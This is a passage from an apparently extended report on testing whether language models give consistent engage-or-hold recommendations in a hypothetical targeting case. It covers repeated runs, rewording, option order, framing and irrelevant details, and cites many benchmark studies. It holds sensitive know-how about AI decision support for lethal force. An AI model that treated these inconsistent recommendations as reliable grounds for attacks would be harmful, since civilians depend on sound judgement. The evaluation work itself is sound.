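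Fu and colleagues suggest that testers may be able to estimate the effect from the token probabilities of a single run instead of repeating the run many times. An armed force could do this with a model on its own hardware, but Rabanser and colleagues point out that ordinary access to models such as GPT-4 or Claude does not expose the internal scores. The method would also miss differences in reasoning between runs when a model reasons before it answers. Once the model has concluded that the tube is a mortar, "engage" may have a probability close to 1, even though the reasoning in another run would have ended in "hold". Repeating the whole run is still the direct way to detect these differences.

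### Setting up the test

The tester should first keep everything they can the same across runs, including the exact model version, the standing instructions, the sampling settings, the parsing rules and, where possible, the hardware. If the system fetches maps or message logs, the tester should use the same saved copies in every run. Each run has to start in a new session so that the model's input doesn't include its earlier answers.

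The load on the server is harder to control. If a supplier's server forms different batches when it is busy, twenty runs in one quiet minute may agree more often than twenty runs spread over a week, which are closer to ordinary use. It also helps to run the test at two temperatures. Runs at the operational temperature show the inconsistency that officers will meet, while runs at zero show how much remains without sampling. Rabanser and colleagues used zero wherever they could to isolate this remaining inconsistency, and warn that their results may overstate reliability at higher temperatures.

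The tester then records one decision per run. Refusals, answers that match no option and runs that never finish need their own categories, because leaving them out makes the model look more consistent than it is. The software in Rabanser and colleagues' study automatically retried up to three times after a temporary connection failure. That is reasonable for comparing models, but a test for military use should count the retries, because a commander would have to wait through them.

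The model's reasons are worth recording along with its decisions. One run may answer "hold" because nobody has identified the tube, and another because the model has mistaken the clinic for a building full of friendly troops. If someone corrected that mistake, the two runs would no longer agree. A model's written reasons do not always reflect what produced its answer, but an officer will read them when deciding whether to trust it.

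When a model uses tools, its sequence of actions can also be compared across runs. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, checks whether identical runs select the same tools, in the same order and with the same arguments, meaning the details the model passes to each tool. For a targeting system, the arguments might include coordinates, so two runs that both request another drone pass could send the drone to different places.

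Rabanser and colleagues use two looser scores, one for the mix of actions and one for their order. Suppose the model checks the map, the camera and the clinic register and then answers in one run, but checks the camera before the map in another. The mix is identical, so the first score is 1. For the second, they count the steps that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sequence into the other, and divide by the length of the longer sequence. Here two of the four steps need replacing, so the score is 0.5. The models they tested were considerably better at repeating the mix than the order. Changes in order make a system harder to audit, even when the decisions agree, because an investigator can't assume that the model took the same steps last time.

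### Scoring the decisions

Besides outcome consistency, (2p − 1)², testers can report pairwise agreement, the chance that two runs reach the same decision. If p is the share of runs that say "hold" and the rest say "engage", the agreement is

p² + (1 − p)².

The first term is the chance that both runs return "hold", and the second is the chance that both return "engage". Wording A, with an outcome consistency of 0.49, has an agreement of 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 0.745. The two measures contain the same information, since agreement is always halfway between outcome consistency and 1. Agreement is easier to explain to a commander, but its scale can mislead because a model that chose at random with equal odds would score 0.5.

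With more than two possible decisions, agreement is the sum of the squared shares of each decision. If 60% of runs end in "hold", 30% in a request for another drone pass and 10% in "engage", the agreement is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. Outcome consistency, as Rabanser and colleagues define it, only separates success from failure, so it counts two different wrong answers as the same outcome.

Neither number shows which decision the model makes more often. A model that engages in 15% of runs and one that engages in 85% both have an agreement of 0.745, so testers should also report the rate of "engage" for each case. A commander can use that rate to calculate the likely outcomes over a series of cases. For example, if ten trucks are described as in wording A and the decisions are independent, the chance that the model holds for all ten is about 20%.

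A small number of runs makes a model look more consistent than it is. The true outcome consistency of a coin toss is 0, but five runs can never split evenly, and the average score over many five-run tests is 0.2. With three runs it is 0.33. Rabanser and colleagues had a related problem in an early version of their study, where an adjustment for small samples gave a score of 0 to every task without unanimous results. They explain the correction on their online dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The corrected formula describes only the runs that took place. This is sensible for comparing models, but a weapons reviewer needs to know how consistent a model would be in further runs, which the formula does not estimate.

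### Fifteen models on two sets of tasks

Rabanser and colleagues applied these scores to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the model deals with simulated airline customers and can issue refunds or change bookings. The group used only 26 of the 50 τ-bench tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. They ran each model on each task five times. They also did runs with reworded instructions, changed data formats and technical faults such as timeouts.

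From all this they calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

- **Consistency:** the outcome, the mix of actions, their order, and the computing resources used.
- **Robustness:** whether the model still succeeds after technical faults, changes of data format and rewording.
- **Predictability:** three measures of whether the model's stated confidence matches its results. This differs from the usual sense in weapons reviews, which concerns what people can foresee.
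- **Safety:** how often the model broke rules such as checking a customer's identity, and how serious the breaches were.

The overall reliability score averages the first three groups. It excludes safety because a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1% could still have a good average. This reasoning applies even more strongly to weapons.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. On the Princeton dashboard, outcome consistency averaged over the two benchmarks ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. Princeton reports individual τ-bench results in *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The GAIA scores come from Princeton's *Benchmark*, and entries in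 its *Agent* and *Provider* identify the two models.

| Model | Benchmark | Successful runs | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.761 |
| GPT-5.2 | τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.795 |
| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.829 |
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 79.2% | 0.84 |

Three decimal places make the τ-bench scores look further apart than they are. The published percentages fit three runs per task, not five. With three runs, a score of 0.829 means that a model had mixed results on five of the 26 tasks, 0.795 means six and 0.761 means seven. GPT-5.5 succeeded far more often than GPT-5.2 but had mixed results on only one fewer task, which is too small a difference to support a claim that the newer model is more consistent. On GAIA, GPT-5.5's score of 0.60 implies that at least one in five pairs of runs ended differently.

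The models also varied in how much computation they used on identical tasks, especially on GAIA. That would matter under a deadline, because a "hold" that takes five seconds in one run and two minutes in the next may come too late.

A model's stated confidence might help an officer decide which answers to check first, but it would be a weak basis for accepting the rest unchecked. Average confidence is closer to the actual success rate in recent models than in older ones, but Rabanser and colleagues found no consistent improvement in how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-5.5 on τ-bench, a randomly chosen success had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure about 72% of the time, according to Princeton, compared with 50% for guessing.

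None of the tasks involves the use of force, and repeated runs in wargames come closer to the decisions at issue here. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow sample, that they ran each with only one set of supporting software, and that they relied on a language model to judge safety. Their newest models are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so later models need their own tests. The rule of proportionality leaves far more to judgement than an airline's written refund policy, so it would be surprising if models were more consistent about a tube near a clinic than about a refund, though these results don't test that.

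### Whether more capable models are more consistent

A model that is always right gives consistent answers, so a supplier might argue that inconsistency will disappear as models improve. Rabanser and colleagues accept that this would be true of a perfect model, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep devising harder ones.

Their comparison by size gives the supplier little support, because smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Their suggested explanation is that larger models can approach a task in more ways and so use different approaches on different runs.

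Princeton's dashboard offers some evidence that more accurate agents are also more consistent. The four most accurate agents, which succeeded in about 75–80% of runs, have outcome consistencies of 0.81 to 0.87, while the next ten range from 0.55 to 0.73. But the least accurate agent, which succeeded in 17% of runs, scores 0.80.

Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. If a model's average success rate is a, its average outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0 for a model that succeeds half the time, 0.36 at 80% and 0.44 at 17%, so a model that nearly always fails will look fairly consistent. The four leading agents are well above their minimum, which suggests that they really do repeat their outcomes more often. Accuracy is still a poor guide to any particular model's consistency. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 62.8% of runs with a consistency of 0.60, while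 another agent on Princeton's list succeeded in 68.5% with a consistency of 0.84.

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes models more consistent. Yuan and colleagues found that models that reasoned first were generally more sensitive to the hardware, and a longer text gives a near-tie more opportunities to flip. Rabanser and colleagues found that reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, although their reliability improved less than their accuracy. Both findings can be true, because Yuan and colleagues tested small models on hard mathematics, while the reliability score covers much more than repeated outcomes. Two runs can also reason quite differently and reach the same answer. To learn whether reasoning makes a model's decisions steadier, a tester should therefore compare the decisions with reasoning switched on and off, where the model allows it.

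Repeating only the borderline cases saves effort, but it cannot show whether a model is also inconsistent on the apparently clear ones. Leaving those out would be justified if models were consistent on easy and hopeless cases and wavered only in between. Rabanser and colleagues looked for this pattern across GAIA's three levels of difficulty and mostly did not find it. Consistency usually rose or fell steadily as the tasks became harder. Difficulty in web research is not the same as legal ambiguity, so the pattern may still hold for targeting.

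## Testing changes of wording, layout and option order

To measure prompt sensitivity, a tester changes the prompt, keeps the facts and the question the same, and counts how often the model's decision changes. This helps show what happens when another officer describes the same scene in different words, which repeating a single prompt cannot do. The count means little unless the versions are equivalent and the tester has separated the effect of wording from run-to-run inconsistency.

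### Preparing the versions

The tester starts with one report and collects several paraphrases of it, preferably from the people who will write the real prompts, since their wording will be less tidy than a language model's. People who know the subject then compare each paraphrase with the original and reject any that adds, drops or changes a fact. They should do this before anyone sees the model's answers, because reviewers who have seen a surprising result can too easily find a difference in meaning to excuse it.

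A faulty rewording can spoil a test. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) studied language models that act as judges, reading a text and returning a verdict such as "yes" or "no". An earlier version of the benchmark contained an instruction that reversed the meaning of the answers, so models with consistent views looked inconsistent. In the rebuilt version, software checks that both instructions in a pair allow the same answers with the same meaning. No independent person or model scored whether the forty pairs ask for the same judgement, although the paper prints all the instructions so that readers can compare them. "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" look equivalent, but in a test on lethal force, people would need to confirm that two descriptions of a truck near a clinic are equivalent too.

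The tester also changes the order in which the prompt lists the options, because a model may pick the same letter whatever it stands for. In an example from *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), the small model Phi-3-mini was asked which type of energy a radiator gives off, and it correctly answered "A", which stood for heat. It still answered "A" when the options were rotated so that A stood for electrical, solar or light energy. From the original order alone, the tester would have concluded that the model knew the answer.

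In that example A is always the first option, so the result does not reveal whether the letter or the position attracted the model. The tester can find out by varying the two separately. The truck case needs four versions:

| First option | Second option | Answer if the model always picks the first option | Answer if it always picks "A" | Answer if it always judges "hold" correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
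| A. hold | B. engage | hold | hold | hold |
| A. engage | B. hold | engage | engage | hold |
| B. hold | A. engage | hold | engage | hold |
| B. engage | A. hold | engage | hold | hold |

*Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) applies the same idea to rating scales. It reverses the scale so that 1 means "very positive" instead of "very negative", and tests other changes of order separately. Five options have 120 possible orders, but five rotations are enough to put every option in every position once.

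Layout changes include turning a paragraph into a list, moving the question from the end of the report to the beginning, changing the punctuation between items, and adding the typos people make in a hurry. Changing one feature at a time shows which ones matter. A few versions should still combine several changes, because real prompts will differ in more than one way.

Each version needs several runs. A tester who ran each wording once and saw "hold" under wording A and "engage" under wording B could not tell whether the wording caused the difference. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent each item to a model four times, twice with one instruction and twice with the other. They used the agreement between identical prompts as a baseline for judging the agreement between prompts with different instructions.

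The tester should also report the number of versions, because a case with more versions has more chances to flip. *PSF-Med* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images. MedGemma-4B changed its answer under at least one paraphrase for 12.4% of the questions that had three paraphrases and 18.2% of those that had five. A single paraphrase changed the answer only 4.8% of the time. All three figures come from the same model and the same set of images, so a supplier could choose whichever looked best.

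### How much of the truck model's variation comes from wording

In the invented truck case, the model answers "hold" in 85% of runs under wording A and 30% under wording B. Suppose that half of all prompts use each wording, and count "hold" as 1 and "engage" as 0. The variance of a yes-or-no decision is p(1 − p), where p is the share of "hold" answers. Over all the prompts that share is 57.5%, so the total variance is

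0.575 × 0.425 = 0.244.

Run-to-run inconsistency contributes 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275 for wording A and 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 for wording B, an average of 0.169. The rest comes from the wording. Each wording's share of "hold" answers lies 0.275 from the overall share, and the square of that distance is

0.275² = 0.076.

Apart from rounding, the two parts add up to the total. Wording therefore accounts for 0.076/0.244, or about 31% of the variance.

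The change of wording turns the model from mostly holding fire to mostly engaging, yet it accounts for only 31% of the variance because the model is also quite inconsistent within each wording. Lowering the temperature would raise that share. If a single token settles the answer, as assumed earlier, wording accounts for about 10% of the variance at temperature 2, 67% at 0.5 and all of it at zero. A supplier could therefore truthfully report a small share after testing at a high temperature. The "hold" rates for each wording are harder to misread, so a report should always include them.

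Some of the gap between two rates from twenty runs each is due to chance, and correcting for this lowers the share attributed to wording from 31% to about 29%. With only one run per wording, the uncorrected calculation would attribute any disagreement entirely to wording.

*JudgeSense* measures the same effect as a loss of agreement. With the earlier figures, two runs of the same wording agree about 66% of the time (the average of 74.5% for A and 58% for B), while two runs of different wordings agree only 36% of the time. The change of wording lowers agreement by 30 percentage points, which is the square of the 55-point gap between the two "hold" rates (0.55² ≈ 0.30).

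Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret this loss when a model agrees with itself in less than 90% of repeats, because a noisy model has little agreement to lose. At temperature 2, the truck model would lose only about 10 points, even with the same underlying scores. Their rule would also exclude the truck model at temperature 1. That seems too cautious when the loss is as large as 30 points, but the rule does keep testers from mistaking a noisy model's small loss for stability.

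### Why equivalent prompts can produce different decisions

One explanation is that models favour particular positions or labels regardless of what the options contain. According to *Bits or permutations?* (2026), Zheng and colleagues argued in a study first released in 2023 that the labels A, B, C and D were a main cause. Their explanation can be tested because a preference for certain label tokens should move when the labels change, as *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) points out. The direction of the bias is disputed, according to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values. Some researchers found that models favoured "A" even when the options were in random order, while others found that models favoured the options that came last.

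A small preference for the first option matters mostly in close cases, so a test made up of easy cases could miss it entirely. Under wording B, the truck model's score for "engage" leads by 0.85. If the first option in the list gained one extra point, the model would answer "hold" in 54% of runs with "hold" first and 14% with "engage" first. If "hold" had started with a lead of 6 points, the model would answer "hold" in more than 99% of runs in either order. *Bits or permutations?* cites a study by Tamba that fits this arithmetic. Tamba ran every order of the options on four commercial models and could detect position bias only where their accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%.

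A second explanation is causal attention, which means that a typical language model processes each token using only the tokens before it. If the instruction "answer engage or hold" comes before the report, the model processes both options without any information about the truck. It can combine the options with the facts only after it has processed the whole prompt. Standing instructions usually come first, so this order would be common in practice.

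Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested this explanation on 21 models with up to 9 billion parameters, using four sets of reading-comprehension questions. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came after them, which is about the same as with no passage. Older types of model that can read in both directions showed almost no gap.

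Ok and Lee also intervened in the models directly. When the passage came first and they stopped the models from using it to process the options, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%. When the passage came last and they repeated the options after it, accuracy rose by 8.2 points. These results are good evidence that reading direction causes much of this effect. The gap halved when the models reasoned before answering and shrank by 83% in a larger Gemini model, so the effect is probably smaller in current systems that reason at length. Reading direction cannot explain why a model would favour the letter A, or why one synonym would work better than another.

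A third account, in Liu and Chu's *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026), treats the model as a mathematical function of its input. The model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers and transforms the list layer by layer, and the probability of the next token depends on the result. For two prompts with the same meaning, let h₀ and h₁ be their lists at some layer. If the lists are close together, then approximately

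|change in log probability| ≤ ‖gradient‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

The gradient measures how sharply the output changes with small changes in the list, and the last term is the distance between the model's internal representations of the two prompts. In the truck case, the log probability of "hold" changes by about 1.04 between wordings A and B, so the product on the right must be at least roughly that large.

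In the language models Liu and Chu examined, equivalent prompts moved further apart as the models processed them, so two prompts that look nearly identical to a reader can end up far apart inside the model. In Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, the distance rose from close to zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to offset this increase. By contrast, an image classifier they trained brought pictures of the same kind of object together, as one might expect a good model to do with equivalent prompts.

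A high upper limit allows a large change in the output but does not guarantee one. Liu and Chu provide more direct evidence, finding that forcing the distance to zero at a chosen layer consistently reduced the models' sensitivity. They also found that typing errors moved prompts further apart than stray punctuation did, and that replacing words with synonyms moved them least. This matters for armed forces whose operators type under pressure. But the models had at most 4 billion parameters, and the analysis covers only the next token, so it provides little evidence about long reasoning.

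Liu and Chu report that, across 12 prompt templates and 500 questions from each set, the template usually explained more of the variation in the correct answer's score than the question did. But a template can change that score a lot without changing the decision, because adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Measuring how much the template matters to a commander therefore requires counting the decisions themselves, as in the truck calculation.

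### From the early studies to JudgeSense

The most widely quoted figures come from 2023 and 2024. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites Sclar and colleagues' finding that changing only the formatting could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. *GYROval* cites Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, who found that performance fell by 13% to 75% when they reordered the options. These studies showed that the problem existed, but they are a poor guide to its present size because the models they tested are now several generations old.

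In their own experiment, Su and colleagues gave models a few worked examples before each exam question and varied only the character between the examples. They tried 30 characters, including commas, hash signs and question marks. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, the accuracy gap between the best and worst character was 18 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 24 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29 for Gemma 2 9B. For GPT-4o it was 46 points, from 79% with "@" to 33% with "?". Scores for a Llama model almost nine times larger than the 8B version varied at least as much as the smaller model's.

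The gap between the best and worst results is larger than the variation a user would normally see. GPT-4o averaged 69% over all 30 characters with a standard deviation of 9 points, so the result with the question mark was an outlier. A system with a fixed template might never produce it. Ignoring outliers in a weapon would still be unwise, particularly if nobody knows which other characters cause them.

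*JudgeSense* is more useful for judging ordinary rewording because it subtracts each model's disagreement with itself. It covers 880 items and 25 models from eight developers, with almost all of the models run at temperature zero. Excluding results with under 90% repeat agreement, the average loss of agreement due to rewording was as follows.

| Task | Possible answers | Loss of agreement, in percentage points |
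|---|---|---|
| Rate how well a summary holds together | 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | yes or no | 5.7 |
| Choose the better of two responses | A or B | 4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 |

Bellibatlu and colleagues regard a loss of less than 2 points as unimportant. Models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses, and after allowing for this, only the first two losses were clearly above that threshold. A loss of 5.7 points is much less dramatic than the earlier headline results, and some of the newest models lost even less. On the yes-or-no task, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 1.6 points, compared with 10 for an older Gemini Flash. The study includes no OpenAI model. Size did not predict stability in the one model family compared at three sizes.

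The large loss on the rating task came mostly from the five-point scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to "high" and "low", the loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. A targeting system that grades threats from 1 to 5 would probably look less stable than one that answers "engage" or "hold", although many of its changes would be between neighbouring grades. Whether such a change matters depends on where the armed force sets its threshold for action.

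The software around a model can also change the result. When the group ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program instead of sending prompts directly, its agreement with itself on the rating task fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. This result comes from one model in one program, but it is a reason to repeat the test inside the system officers will use.

Newer models appear to handle option order better too. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the correct answer to every MMLU question first, then second, third and fourth, and compared the resulting accuracies. When the models answered directly, the gap between the best and worst position was 15 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and under 4 for GPT-5.2. The researchers conclude that models that reason at length are nearly immune, but they tested only two such models, both from DeepSeek, on multiple-choice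 questions. There were exceptions to the improvement. DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, had a gap of 8 points when it answered directly, slightly more than a Qwen3 model with 8 billion. GPT-5.2's gap was 21 points in Chinese, even when it was instructed to reason step by step.

As with paraphrases, average accuracy can conceal changes in individual answers. A model that scored 90% in all four positions would have a gap of zero, but if it missed a different tenth of the questions each time, its success would depend on the order for 40% of them. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between an original research design and a flawed one, and found that in individual cases they often picked the original in only one of the two orders. Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the most visible effects. When it chose correctly in only one order, its explanation of that choice identified the real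 flaw 92% of the time, so it could evidently recognise the flaw even though the order affected its choice.

### Whether the sensitivity is an artefact of scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. Some scoring software compares the probabilities of the option letters without using the model's reply, and some looks for an exact string. If a new wording leads the model to give the right answer in another form, such software may mark it wrong, so the model's answer seems to have changed when only its phrasing has.

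Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They scored the answers both with the usual software and with a language model that judged whether each reply matched the correct answer in meaning. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under the usual scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the language model scored the answers, the standard deviation was half a point.

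The model rankings also became steadier. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 would mean identical rankings under every template. The improvement was smaller on GPQA, a harder set of science questions, where the correlation for the same models rose from 0.15 to 0.50. On mathematics problems, the usual software already recognised equivalent answers, and scoring by meaning made almost no difference.

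This is convincing evidence that some of the early figures were too high. The same objection may apply to Su and colleagues' results, since accuracy can fall either because a model chose another answer or because it gave the same one in an unexpected form. *Bits or permutations?* cites a 2024 comparison as further support, which found that when models' written answers disagreed with the probabilities of the option letters, the written answers were less sensitive to option order.

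The objection is weaker when the model chooses between actions, because switching between "engage" and "hold" changes the decision however the output is scored. Bellibatlu and colleagues make a similar point about their study, in which the models chose from a small fixed set of answers. They also recorded unreadable replies separately from verdicts.

The software that misreads an answer may be part of the system under test. Suppose a new wording leads the model to write "do not fire", but the parsing software recognises only "hold". An officer reading the reply on a screen would understand it, so Hua and colleagues' scoring by meaning is the fairer test of a decision-support system. An autonomous weapon would have no officer to interpret the reply, and the same parsing failure would occur in the field, so testers should score the weapon on what its software does with the text.

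Stable rankings help a ministry compare suppliers, but they don't help a commander who already has a model find out whether its answer about this truck depends on the wording. For each benchmark in Hua and colleagues' study, people checked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Correctness depended on the template for 27% of the questions overall and 48% of those from GPQA. Scoring errors cannot explain these changes, because people judged the meaning of every answer.

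Faghih and colleagues found that gains and losses cancelled out in GPT-4.1 as in the older GPT-3.5. Taking GPT-4.1's most frequent result across the paraphrases changed its accuracy on short factual questions by only 0.1 percentage points, yet its results differed between wordings for 30% of the questions. Some of these differences were between a wrong answer and no answer, which the study counted separately. In targeting, correctly holding fire on one truck does not make up for unlawfully attacking another.

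In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) avoid the scoring problem by having models recommend one of a fixed set of actions, with no answer counted as correct. They gave each prompt to eight recent models five times at temperature 1, with the options in a new random order each time. On the prompts about escalation, all five runs agreed 43% of the time, and at least four agreed 67% of the time. Shuffling the options keeps a preference for one position from consistently favouring the same action, but it also means that disagreement between runs could come from either option order or run-to-run inconsistency. Testing a few fixed orders several times each would help separate the two.

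## Testing framing and irrelevant detail, and comparing models with people

In a framing test, researchers deliberately change a prompt's emphasis, or add a sentence that should not affect the decision, and count how often the decision changes. When they reword a prompt or reorder its options, they try to keep the emphasis the same. Armed forces would find variations in framing and detail hard to remove, because every report frames its facts in some way and most include irrelevant details. Researchers have run similar tests on people, so the results are also relevant to the common defence of language models that officers are inconsistent too.

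### Building a framing test

The simplest framing test describes one outcome in two ways. Suppose planners know that the tube on the truck is a mortar and that twenty civilians are in the clinic, and they expect an attack to kill four of the civilians. Researchers tell the model in one prompt that four of the twenty will die, and in the other that sixteen of the twenty will survive. Both prompts need to include the total. Without it, "sixteen will survive" doesn't show how many will die, so the two prompts would contain different facts.

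A test of framing has to change only the framing. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, kept the case, the model, the sampling procedure and the answer format fixed and changed only the instruction. For example, when a model had to judge how one sentence related to another, one instruction emphasised support and another emphasised contradiction. Similarly, one version of a targeting prompt could ask for signs that a truck is military, and another could ask for signs that it is civilian.

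Kim and colleagues define frame sensitivity as the share of cases in which at least two frames produce different answers. They also calculate a bias shift, the rate of an answer under the frame that favours it minus its rate under a neutral prompt. Suppose that, out of a hundred trucks, a new frame changes ten decisions from "hold" to "engage" and ten from "engage" to "hold". Frame sensitivity is 20%, but the bias shift is zero. A commander needs both, because the first is the share of trucks whose treatment depended on the frame and the second shows whether the frame would increase the number of attacks. As with paraphrases, the tester has to run each version several times to separate the frame's effect from run-to-run inconsistency.

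Other tests contrast acting with refraining. Omission bias is a preference for doing nothing. A model that answers "no" when asked whether to fire may have judged the attack wrong, but it may also favour inaction or the word "no". The tester can separate these explanations by changing both the question and what happens by default. In one version of the truck case, the launcher holds until an operator orders it to fire, while in the other it fires at the end of a countdown unless an operator cancels. The last three columns show what happens to the truck if the model follows a single habit throughout.

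| By default the launcher | Question | Always answers "no" | Always keeps the default | Always judges the attack wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| holds | Should the operator order it to fire? | hold | hold | hold |
| holds | Should the operator let it keep holding? | engage | hold | hold |
| fires | Should the operator cancel? | engage | engage | hold |
| fires | Should the operator let it fire? | hold | engage | hold |

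The first row is probably the version most testers would think of, and on its own it cannot distinguish the three habits.

### Telling an irrelevant detail from a relevant one

A passage can be on topic but irrelevant to the decision. *Reading Too Much into Context* (Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants the cheapest hotel that offers free cancellation and is within ten minutes' walk of a station. A review praising the lobby of a hotel without free cancellation is about hotels, but it gives the user no reason to book that one. In tests with a correct answer, Zheng and colleagues fix in advance the rule that determines the answer and the facts the rule uses. A detail is irrelevant if adding it doesn't change the rule's answer.

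The law of war and the rules of engagement determine which details are relevant to a decision on lethal force. A tester can ask whether a detail changes what the tube probably is, who might be hurt, what the attack would achieve, or what else the commander could do. The end of the operator's shift changes none of these, but the clinic's closing at noon matters because fewer people would then be nearby. A report that a similar truck carried a mortar along the same road yesterday is weakly relevant. The colour of the clinic's roof could matter if a colour marks protected buildings in that area. Officers and lawyers should classify the details before the test, and leave out or report separately any they disagree about.

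The test also needs two kinds of control. One adds a neutral passage, because extra text can change the answer whatever its slant. Zheng and colleagues found that neutral passages about work arrangements raised models' preference for remote work by almost 8 percentage points. The other control adds a detail that ought to change the decision, such as a clear view of an oxygen cylinder, because otherwise a model that ignored every addition would get a perfect score.

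### Acting, refraining and answering "no"

Of the civilian tests, moral dilemmas are the closest to the choice between "engage" and "hold", and researchers can also give them to people. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, began by comparing several models with 285 people on 22 dilemmas. In the dilemmas where a moral rule conflicted with the overall balance of harms and benefits, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more strongly than the people did.

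A version of the paper titled *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* describes three further studies. In the second study, with 474 people, most models also leaned towards answering "no", a bias people did not show, so the models' decision or advice flipped when the question's wording changed. The third study repeated the comparison with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases appeared again in the models but not in the human participants. In the fourth study, the researchers compared models with and without fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and concluded that the biases probably arise during fine-tuning.

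An omission bias would usually make a weapon less likely to fire, but it would make a launcher that fires unless someone cancels more likely to fire. The bias towards "no" is harder to guard against, because it would favor attacking if a programmer worded the question as "Is there any reason to hold fire?"

The human participants were not officers deciding about targets. Some of the models' apparent moral leaning may also be a response to labels. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They argue that earlier conclusions about the moral judgements of language models therefore cannot stand. Later researchers have tried to separate the causes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) divides yes-no bias into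 stance, position, word and verdict, and *OMIT the Action* (2026) aims to measure an omission bias that does not depend on framing. Until testers separate these causes for targeting prompts, a model's tendency to answer "hold" is weak evidence that it is cautious.

### Irrelevant details in patient messages

Medical advice is a test closer to ordinary use, because patients write in many styles and the correct treatment seldom depends on the style. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) took questions from cancer patients and health posts from Reddit and altered them in nine ways. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the language more uncertain or more colourful, added exclamation marks, typing errors or blank space, and put the whole text in lower or upper case. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered each version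 at least three times.

The alterations changed the models' advice on whether patients should manage the problem themselves in about 7–9% of cases on average. Colourful language changed it in 12.9% of cases, typing errors in 7.0% and extra blank space in 6.4%. The same kinds of alteration changed advice about whether to come in for a visit less often, in 1–5% of cases. Many of the changes would have reduced patients' care, and some of these were errors. Gourabathina and colleagues also found that extra blank space led to about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones.

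Some of the alterations may have changed relevant facts. The group excluded conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer, where gender obviously matters. But one of the Reddit posts they print is about when a patient with heart flutters needs medicine to prevent a stroke, and doctors have long used a stroke-risk score that adds a point for female patients, so a change of gender might justify a different answer. Uncertain language is also debatable, because a patient who only thinks she has a fever has reported something slightly different. Typing errors and blank space don't alter the medical facts, yet they still changed the advice. The models are now old, so the result is more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating how current systems behave.

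A more recent medical study is weaker. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, on 100 exam questions for each kind of change. In one example, a model correctly identified chronic lung disease in a 72-year-old smoker, but chose fluid on the lungs after the sentences were rearranged. Alkaeed reports that accuracy fell from 98–99% to 94–95% when the sentence structure changed, but those figures match the paper's rates of valid responses, so they are poor evidence of how often a diagnosis changed. The paper's review of earlier work is more useful. It cites Bolton and colleagues, who found that distracting sentences cut performance by 20% for a Llama 2 model and 38% for a Mistral model, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more stable.

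### Text the model happens to read

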